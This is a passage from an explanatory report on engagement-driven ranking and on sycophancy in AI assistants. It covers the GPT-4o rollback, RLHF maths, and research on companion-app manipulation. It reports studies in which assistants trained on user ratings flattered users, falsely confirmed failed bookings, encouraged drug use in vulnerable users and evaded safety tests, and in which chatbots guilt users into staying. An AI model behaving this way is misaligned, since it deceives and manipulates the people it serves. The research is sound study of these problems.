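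These findings weaken the simple claim that companies profit by giving people bad content. *Ranking by Engagement* says that platform leaders would give up a lot of engagement for more daily users, and would even accept fewer daily users for a while if they were confident of having more later. But that confidence is hard to gain when the benefit takes two years to appear and a team with six-month targets can see the short-term loss immediately. The workshop also reported no consensus on how to estimate which ranking weights maximise long-term retention.

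The conflict remains wherever something bad for users keeps them coming back. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes a business model in which platforms capture attention to show advertisements. None of the quality scores the workshop discussed limits how long anyone scrolls. The examples are also a favourable sample, because companies have more reason to describe changes that helped both users and the business than ones they abandoned for reducing profits.

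Companies also have trouble detecting whether users are better off. In a 2018 comparison, Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%, but a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Most ranking changes have effects too small to appear in such surveys, so launch teams are likely to favor a measurable gain in use over an uncertain gain in well-being.

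### Do surveys record only good intentions?

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than surveys, because people may give answers that sound respectable. Someone who says they want documentaries may spend every evening watching pranks. If survey answers reflect only who people would like to be, a feed built from them would be worthy but dull, and people would stop using it.

The workshop gave reasons to be sceptical of survey results. Participants had found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and answers about whether the post is good for the world. It is also hard to get people to choose anything below a 4 on a five-point scale, which is why YouTube tried options running up to "absolutely outstanding" in one of its surveys. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can experiment with wording until it finds an innocent-sounding question whose answers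 justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

The answers in the Twitter audit don't look especially virtuous, however. Participants filtered out political attacks on their own side but kept attacks on their opponents, whereas people trying to impress a researcher might have rejected both. They also rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, which would be unlikely if they were simply expressing disapproval of algorithms.

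Epstein and colleagues found that the values people claimed to hold agreed with the accounts they followed and the posts they liked and reposted. Behaviour and surveys therefore don't always conflict, and whether they do depends largely on which behaviour a platform counts. This evidence isn't decisive, because a repost is public and may be as much for show as a survey answer. Hiding a post is less of a performance, and Cunningham and colleagues report that such negative feedback is often highly correlated with survey answers.

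Behaviour also depends heavily on how a company presents a choice. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch on a setting to do so, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Treating both figures as revealed preferences would give contradictory estimates of how many people want like counts hidden. Between 1% and 10% of Twitter users switched off the ranked timeline, which is likewise poor evidence that everyone else preferred it.

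Companies have begun combining the two kinds of evidence. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they used surveys about individual items. But according to a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, the use of surveys as recommendation signals is "far from pervasive". Pinterest has published its own overview of signals beyond engagement. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, warns that careless ranking can show users the "car crash we can't look away from", according to Social Media Today.

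Some platforms ask users about a whole session instead of a single post, which could show when someone has seen too many posts. They ask at the start of the next visit, when the impulse that kept the person scrolling has probably passed, so they get no answers from people who don't come back.

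## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and training on user approval

People who rate an AI assistant's reply are often judging a verdict on their own essay, business plan or quarrel with a sister, whereas people who rate a post on X are usually judging something a stranger wrote for a wide audience. Most people like to hear that they are right, so a company that trains on ratings of its assistant may end up with one that tells them so too often. Researchers call this sycophancy: agreeing with, flattering or validating users even when this is inaccurate or against the users' interests. It became conspicuous in ChatGPT in April 2025, after OpenAI added users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind the product.

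### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By 27 April staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

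The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of "memory" (the details ChatGPT retains about a person from earlier conversations), and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. Each signal has a weight, like the predictions in X's ranking formula, so adding a new one can reduce the influence of the others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

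A small change in how training signals are weighted might favor flattery even if nobody at the company decided to reward it. In an invented example, a user wants to leave his job to sell a doubtful gadget. A frank answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal carries 90% of the weight and predicted thumbs-ups carry 10%, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.66 to 0.54. If the primary signal's share drops to 70%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.62 to 0.58.

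OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it calls its explanation an "early assessment". Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but the company suspects that several of them combined to contribute to the problem. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post reports a test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the harm came from training on user approval.

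### Why the launch tests looked good

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, checked its safety, had experienced staff talk to it and tried it on a small number of users in an A/B test. Results on the fixed tests generally looked good, including on those that covered behaviour. The safety checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In the A/B test, people seemed to like the new model.

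Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but no launch test measured it. Managers had to choose between a few people's unease and favourable metrics. They released the model because users liked it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

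The A/B test was weak evidence because it repeated the bias in the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, then judged it by thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on all three measures. YouTube's held-back survey answers have a similar weakness. At OpenAI, the testers' impressions were the only reported evidence of a problem that didn't depend on users' approval.

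### From a mild preference to frequent agreement

In 2023, before the update, Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) built on that finding in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where they worked out when training on such a preference makes a model agree with false claims more often than it did before.

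Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds. The model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects him, and every possible answer has a reward score r. In the idealised form of RLHF, training changes the probability of each answer like this:

new probability = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If p is the share of answers that agreed with the user before training, that share changes by

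p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers and m₀ is its average over the correcting ones. Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time before training, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means raters prefer agreement about 73% of the time. With β = 1, training multiplies the weight of agreement by e, or about 2.72. The weights become 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 for agreeing and 0.8 for correcting, so after training the model agrees 0.54 / 1.34 = 40% of the time. The table continues this calculation and adds two variants.

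| Training pressure β | Agreement scores higher, starts at 20% | Agreement scores higher, starts at 1% | Correction scores higher, starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 3% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 7% | 3% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% | 1% |

In the first variant, raters prefer agreement 73% of the time, but the trained model agrees 83% of the time, and more pressure would raise that figure further. The formula does not stop the increase once the model is as agreeable as people want. In the second, training does less damage because the model rarely made the mistake to begin with. In the third, the same procedure makes the model more honest because the raters prefer corrections.

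When β is small, the condition depends only on whether agreeing answers have the higher average score. With stronger training, a few exceptional answers can matter more than the average. Suppose that correcting answers all score 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −1 and the tenth, which is charming, scores 3. Agreeing answers then have the lower average, −0.6, and light training (β = 0.2) reduces their share from 20% to 19%. At β = 1 their share rises to 37%, because the charming answers have become much more common. A company that tested the model only early in training would see sycophancy falling.

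To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. This supports the mechanism, although correction scored higher on most questions.

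The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. ChatGPT users give thumbs-up ratings to answers to their own prompts, whereas paid raters usually judge replies to somebody else's question.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false claim. They prove that the smallest sufficient penalty is log(m₁/m₀)/β, which in the first variant is exactly one point. This would keep agreement at its original 20% however strong the training, but wouldn't reduce it. The penalty also requires software that can recognise both a false claim and a reply that endorses it. Replies often endorse a claim only by omission, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. Earlier work by other researchers found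 that this kind of penalty reduces sycophancy in practice.

### Agreement that doesn't come from ratings

User approval is only one possible source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saved versions of openly available models. The earliest, called base models, had only learned to predict text. Later ones had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and some had then been trained on preferences.

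In one test, the researchers gave each model a multiple-choice question preceded by a claim such as "I think the answer is B." Even the base models shifted towards the option named in the claim, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger described as usually wrong. This kind of deference therefore exists before any training on approval.

In another test, the model answered first and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models changed more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence, and some changed many they had given with high confidence. When the user instead named a wrong option, the released models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases.

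The models already backed down this way after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Preference training then reduced the behavior in the Tülu-3 family of models, but it kept growing in the OLMo-2 family. So removing the thumbs data from an assistant's training would not necessarily stop it from backing down. The main experiments used fairly small models and two-turn conversations, so the rates may differ for the large assistants most people use.

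Yao and colleagues also found a problem with counting how often a model changes its answer. Suppose a base model favours the right answer by a margin of 1, and a user's false claim shifts it by 2 towards the wrong one, so the model switches. After further training, the margin is 5 and the claim still shifts it by 2, so the model keeps its answer. Counting switches makes the trained model look less sycophantic, although the claim influenced both models equally. The wider margin also makes the model less likely to give up a wrong answer when a user tries to correct it.

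The preference data contain a weaker bias than the usual explanation suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade answers from three collections of human comparisons and to judge whether each user's claim was valid. They wanted to separate sycophancy from agreement with users who were right. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

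| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections. Chatbot Arena visitors, who were rating replies to their own questions, strongly preferred replies that took their side when they were in the wrong, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred replies that challenged such claims. This difference fits the suspicion that people are worst at rating answers to their own questions, but the comparison can't prove it because the collections also differ in their questions and instructions. The researchers did this work at Meta, which trains its own assistants.

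Language models that companies use as raters can also reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model using rules that emphasised each of 20 such qualities, and again using rules that emphasised the opposite. The first group of models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The effect is small, especially since the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce it. Twenty qualities chosen at random had effects in both directions.

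### An experiment with simulated thumbs

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which tested what happens when a company trains an assistant directly on users' ratings. For ethical and practical reasons, they simulated the users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the assistant, and in most of the experiments a second copy of the same model played the users. After each batch of conversations, the simulated users gave thumbs-ups or thumbs-downs, and the researchers trained the assistant on those ratings. They repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

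The assistant began as a model with safety training, which behaved well in almost every case. The researchers put it in four situations:

- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, described the temptation to a therapy chatbot and approved of encouragement.
- Users asked for a booking, the booking software failed without their seeing it, and they disliked hearing about the error.
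- Users who were undecided about a harmful act, such as trying smoking, asked for advice. If they went ahead, they enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

Within a few rounds the assistant was encouraging drug use, telling people that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the dangers of smoking and endorsing extreme political views. The false booking confirmations are a different problem from flattery, because the user approves only until he finds out that the booking failed.

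Not everyone in distress is likely to reward bad advice, so the researchers changed the therapy experiment to make only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and give everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the researchers stopped describing the vulnerable users as gullible, because other cues in their histories were enough to identify them.

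Average approval rates can hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose that half of all replies earn a thumbs-up, and a new version raises the rate to 90% among the most vulnerable 2% of users by telling them what they want to hear. If nothing changes for the other users, the overall rate rises from 50% to 50.8%. An A/B test would show a small improvement, and a tester who tried the model for an afternoon would probably see only its good behavior. Training on paid raters' judgments gives a model less opportunity to tailor its answers in this way, since it usually has no information about the person judging them, while an assistant with memory has a good deal of information about its users.

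As one remedy, the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, though no version they tried worked best in every case. In the booking task, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings. The assistant instead learned to talk people out of the trip, a subtler tactic that earned the same approval. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

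Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to distinguish the trained models from the originals. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores didn't change. Adding safety examples even improved the scores of models that were still harmful, so a company relying on those tests would have thought it had solved the problem.

Similar behaviour appeared in a second family of models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model. But Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad behaviour, and they concede that their smoking scenario in particular is unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist. Finding out how many real people would give a thumbs-up to encouragement to relapse would require data from a company that collects these ratings.

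### How flattering advice affects people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines personal advice, where no answer key exists, and includes experiments with human participants. The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, took the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models disagreed with that verdict 51% of the time. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) gives the example of someone who left rubbish in a park that had no bins. Reddit users considered this plainly wrong, but a model called it reasonable.

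The 51% figure shows that the models were poor guides to the community's opinion, but it doesn't show by itself that they lean towards the user. The models had to answer guilty or not guilty, so a coin toss would have found half of these people not guilty, and the test contained no posts where the writer was in the right for comparison.

The researchers also collected over 6,000 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying or neglecting a duty. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that clearly took a side. But a typical model took a clear side on only about 1,430 of the statements, so it explicitly endorsed the act in about a tenth of all cases. On general requests for advice, however, the models endorsed people's actions much more often than human advisers did.

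The experiments then tested whether such endorsements affect people. In the first, 804 people read one of four Reddit conflicts and imagined themselves as the writer, whom the community had judged to be wrong. Each person then saw, at random, an AI reply that sided with either the writer or the community. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Everyone then answered questions, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the average answer was with the flattering AI.

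| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

People also trusted the flattering AI 6% to 9% more. On the 7-point scale, people who discussed their own conflicts with it were about one point surer of being right and about half a point less willing to make amends. One likely reason is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often. The results hardly changed when the researchers allowed for personality, age or attitudes towards AI.

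A company that trained on ratings like these would reinforce the replies that made people less willing to apologise, because those replies would earn more thumbs-ups and perhaps more return visits. OpenAI's promise to focus more on long-term satisfaction would help only if people came to regret the advice, and someone who loses a friend by never apologising may not blame the chatbot.

However, the second experiment compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to call people's behaviour unreasonable and morally unacceptable, rather than with a neutral one. Some of the difference may have arisen because the harsh criticism made people doubt themselves, and a balanced adviser's effect might have fallen anywhere between the two. People may also have preferred the flattering chatbot partly because the other one was unpleasant. No one had established who was at fault in these private conflicts,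 so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right. The researchers measured people's intentions but didn't check whether anyone apologised or used the chatbot again.

A larger version appeared in the journal *Science* in March 2026 as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that the 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the researchers also tested two simple remedies, a neutral, machine-like tone and a notice that the reply came from an AI, and neither reduced the effect. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, said in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* that what mattered was "what the AI tells you about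 your actions", so a company can't solve the problem by making its assistant sound less gushing.

### Do sycophancy tests measure flattery?

Most research on sycophancy involves no users. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier studies and found none that measured how people perceive the behaviour. Researchers typically ask a model "Are you sure?" or give it an invented user biography, then count changed answers. A changed answer may reflect a tendency to satisfy the user, or only the model's low confidence in its first answer. An answer adapted to a biography may be appropriately personal advice. The paper suggests calling such results "agreeableness bias" unless people have judged the answers.

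The criticism also applies to much of the newer work. Yao and colleagues read probabilities from inside the models, Williams and colleagues simulated their users, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested personalisation on synthetic users. These methods can show how models behave and how training changes them, but not whether anybody was harmed. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues come closest to showing that.

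The results also suggest that people can't reliably tell when an AI is flattering them. In written comments, participants called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. The GPT-4o update was so extreme that users complained within days. A milder version might have kept earning good ratings from people who mistook its flattery for honest advice.

### After the rollback

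In its first post, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to steer its training and system prompts away from sycophancy. In the second post, which focused on launch decisions, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release, offer volunteers an early trial in some cases, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B test results are good. Under the last rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update. OpenAI didn't promise in either post to stop training on thumbs-up ratings.

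The restored version of GPT-4o remained popular. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company brought it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protests show how strongly some people preferred GPT-4o, but that preference isn't evidence that the model was good for them. Participants in the experiments also rated the flattering chatbot higher than the critical one, even though it left them less willing to make amends.

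ScienceAlert reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, when asked about the *Science* study in March 2026, pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. Independent measurements suggest that some companies have done much better than others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, the newest from early 2026, on 3,298 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst, and several Claude models had rates near the low end. Because the messages were deliberately difficult, these rates don't describe ordinary conversations, but they do show that a company can build a capable assistant that seldom gives in to this kind of pressure.

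The models did worst with the people who most needed correcting. The average rate was 34% when a message signalled that the user didn't want to hear disagreement, compared with 14% when the user seemed open to it.

Inappropriate agreement also rose, by an average of 7 percentage points, when the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message. It rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different person had little effect, and the user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. The profiles were synthetic and more complete than an assistant's real memory might be, so the increase in everyday use could be smaller. But OpenAI had offered more personalisation as part of its response to the April update, and personal details help a model predict what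 a user would like to hear.

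## Chatbots judged by conversation length and return visits

A thumbs-up records a user's opinion of one reply. A chatbot company can also track whether the user writes back, how long she keeps talking and whether she returns the next day. Every user supplies this information without rating anything. These measures are especially tempting for companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, because people who use them seldom have a task to finish and the conversation is the product.

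### Rewarding the next message

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how Chai Research tuned its companion app this way. The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter language model that the company had further trained on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. A much smaller reward model scored its replies.

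The researchers trained the reward model on 50 million partial conversations from the app, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message. A stricter version required two more messages. The reward model learned to predict this label from the reply and the conversation before it. In most of the tests, the chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

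Suppose a user writes that she ought to go to bed. The reward model might give "Sleep well" a 15% chance of getting a reply and "Wait, guess who I saw today" a 70% chance, so the app sends the second. The training data always counts the last message before a user leaves as a failure, even if she left because she felt better or had to get up early. When a user stops because she has had enough, the model is therefore trained to treat the chatbot's last message as a mistake.

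The company also tried a label based on the "retry" button, which users press to get a different reply. It compared three reward models with the plain chatbot for thirty days, using a separate group of new users for each:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't press "retry" | +3.6% | +24.7% |
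| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 new users would have returned on day 30 anyway, the best reward model would raise that to about 13. The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in return visits, so a company that looked only at length would have picked the worst of the three for retention.

Conversation length increased by about 50% with 24 million training examples, and each tenfold increase in data added roughly 11 percentage points. Irvine and colleagues write that performance "has not yet saturated". Star ratings, by contrast, had little room to improve, because users had already given the top mark of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to predict that top mark barely changed conversation length.

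The researchers assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk longer and come back more often. They didn't measure loneliness, sleep, mood or regret, so the 30% gain could reflect people enjoying a good pastime, people struggling to stop, or some of each. The paper is also an unfinished preprint in which a few results still read "X%", though the main comparison is an A/B test with at least 10,000 users in each group.

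### When users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations with three chatbots, and in more than half of the longest ones. The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, the researchers sent a ready-made goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the app's answer.

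The share of answers judged manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative answers, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. A friend might say "Already?" too, and some of these chatbots play dramatic characters, so a stricter judge would have counted fewer cases as manipulative. But in 13% of the manipulative answers, the chatbot used language of physical restraint or implied that the user needed its permission to leave, which is harder to excuse.

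The audit recorded what the chatbots wrote, but it couldn't establish why. The companies may have designed these replies, training for longer conversations may have produced them, or the models may have picked them up from romantic fiction. Chai had published a method that rewards continued conversation, yet its app had the lowest rate of these replies among the five commercial apps. Chai may have changed its software since 2023, but its low rate is a reason not to assume that rewarding engagement always produces such replies.

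To test whether such replies work, the researchers built a companion chatbot and had 1,161 American adults talk to it for 15 minutes, then say goodbye. Each person received one of six answers at random and could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

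| Chatbot's answer to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
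| "I exist solely for you… Please don't leave" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The largest effect was about 80 extra seconds. The abstract's figure of up to 14 times more engagement is relative to a very small baseline, but an extra 80 seconds at the end of every conversation would still be a clear gain in a launch test.

People stayed out of curiosity, not because they expected to enjoy themselves. In a repeat experiment with 1,160 people, curiosity was 15 to 18 points higher on a 100-point scale after the "one more thing" reply than after a plain goodbye, while expected enjoyment was almost the same. The reply worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In three-quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving, which a company counting messages would record as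 further engagement.

The last column of the table is relevant to the argument that customers punish bad products by leaving. People said they would abandon a possessive chatbot, but the hook that kept them longest did no measurable damage. The neutral answer in that experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", so the experiment shows only that the hook was no worse than a cold dismissal. Participants also saw the hook only once, and someone who got it every night might tire of it.

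*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) uses the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interface designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. Users in the study also described limits on how much they could chat, which give a company a way to charge for more. Several of the audited apps carried advertisements, which earn more the longer people stay.

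### Four weeks of daily conversations with ChatGPT

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied whether weeks of conversation with a chatbot do people any good, which a goodbye experiment can't show. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

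The researchers randomly assigned each person a version that used text, a neutral voice, or an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also randomly assigned the subject matter. Some people could discuss anything, some got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, and the rest got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology. Combining the two assignments gave nine conditions.

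People assigned to either voice ended the month slightly less lonely than those assigned to text, by an estimated 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the engaging one, on a scale from 1 to 5. People given personal prompts ended up a little lonelier than those free to choose their topic (by 0.03) but less dependent (by 0.06).

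Even these comparisons aren't purely experimental, because the analysis holds daily use constant and the chatbot version affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.2. The estimates therefore leave out any effect that assigning someone a voice chatbot had by lengthening their conversations. They do suggest that a more engaging design isn't necessarily worse for people who use it for the same amount of time.

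Participants who spent more time with the chatbot finished the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, and reported more compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But participants chose how far to go beyond five minutes a day. Longer use may have made them lonelier, or those who became lonelier during the month may have turned to the chatbot more. Heavy use is also relative here, since the average was 5.3 minutes a day and the highest individual average was under 28.

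Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out that holidays or the time of year caused either change.

### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

The two-selves model describes people who keep consuming after they have stopped benefiting. Psychologists similarly distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually move together, but they can diverge. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a friendly chatbot makes them diverge.

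The researchers controlled the friendliness of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. At a setting of +1, the model was warmest, and it joked, expressed feelings and showed an interest in the relationship. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was unchanged. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

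The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (below 0). The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
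| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The friendly versions were more appealing at first, but most of that advantage disappeared within a month, partly because people came to like the formal ones more. Over the same weeks, sadness at the end of conversations rose, especially with the friendlier versions, and people felt less understood by the AI. Friendly conversations improved mood immediately afterwards by about 2.5 points more than formal ones, but this advantage also shrank.

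Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, these differences are much better evidence of cause than the correlations with heavy use. The result for emotional health is also precise, with a plausible range of only 0.05 standard deviations either way. For social health, a benefit of up to 0.10 is still possible. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the comparison shows that friendliness added nothing to emotional health, but not whether chatbots help at all. Kirk and colleagues therefore ran a second trial, in which 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. People who had discussed politics for four weeks were in slightly better emotional health than this group, and people who had discussed personal matters were about the same. The researchers hadn't randomly divided people between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker.

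The evidence on "wanting" also has weaknesses. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and being sorry that something is ending is different from craving it. The researchers also let everyone say goodbye to the AI at the end, which took some extra time. Overall, 44% did, and the odds were about twice those in the single-conversation trial, but people with friendly versions weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with formal ones.

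The averages combine participants who changed in different ways. Liking and wanting rose together in 45% of participants and fell together in 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more, while 23% wanted it more but liked it less. The study assigned every participant to one of these four groups, however small the changes, so the 23% shouldn't be read as a rate of addiction. Friendly versions added about one person to the group that wanted the AI more but liked it less for every 23 people who used them, and about one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

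Engagement, sadness at parting and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a friendliness setting of about +0.5, and people found the friendliest version less appealing. A company that raised friendliness to increase engagement would therefore stop before the maximum setting. But the median model released in 2025 had a friendliness equivalent to +0.28, so making it friendlier could still increase both engagement and attachment. A company that compared the versions on first conversations would see an engagement advantage almost three times as large as the one that remained by the twentieth.

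### Relief for lonely users

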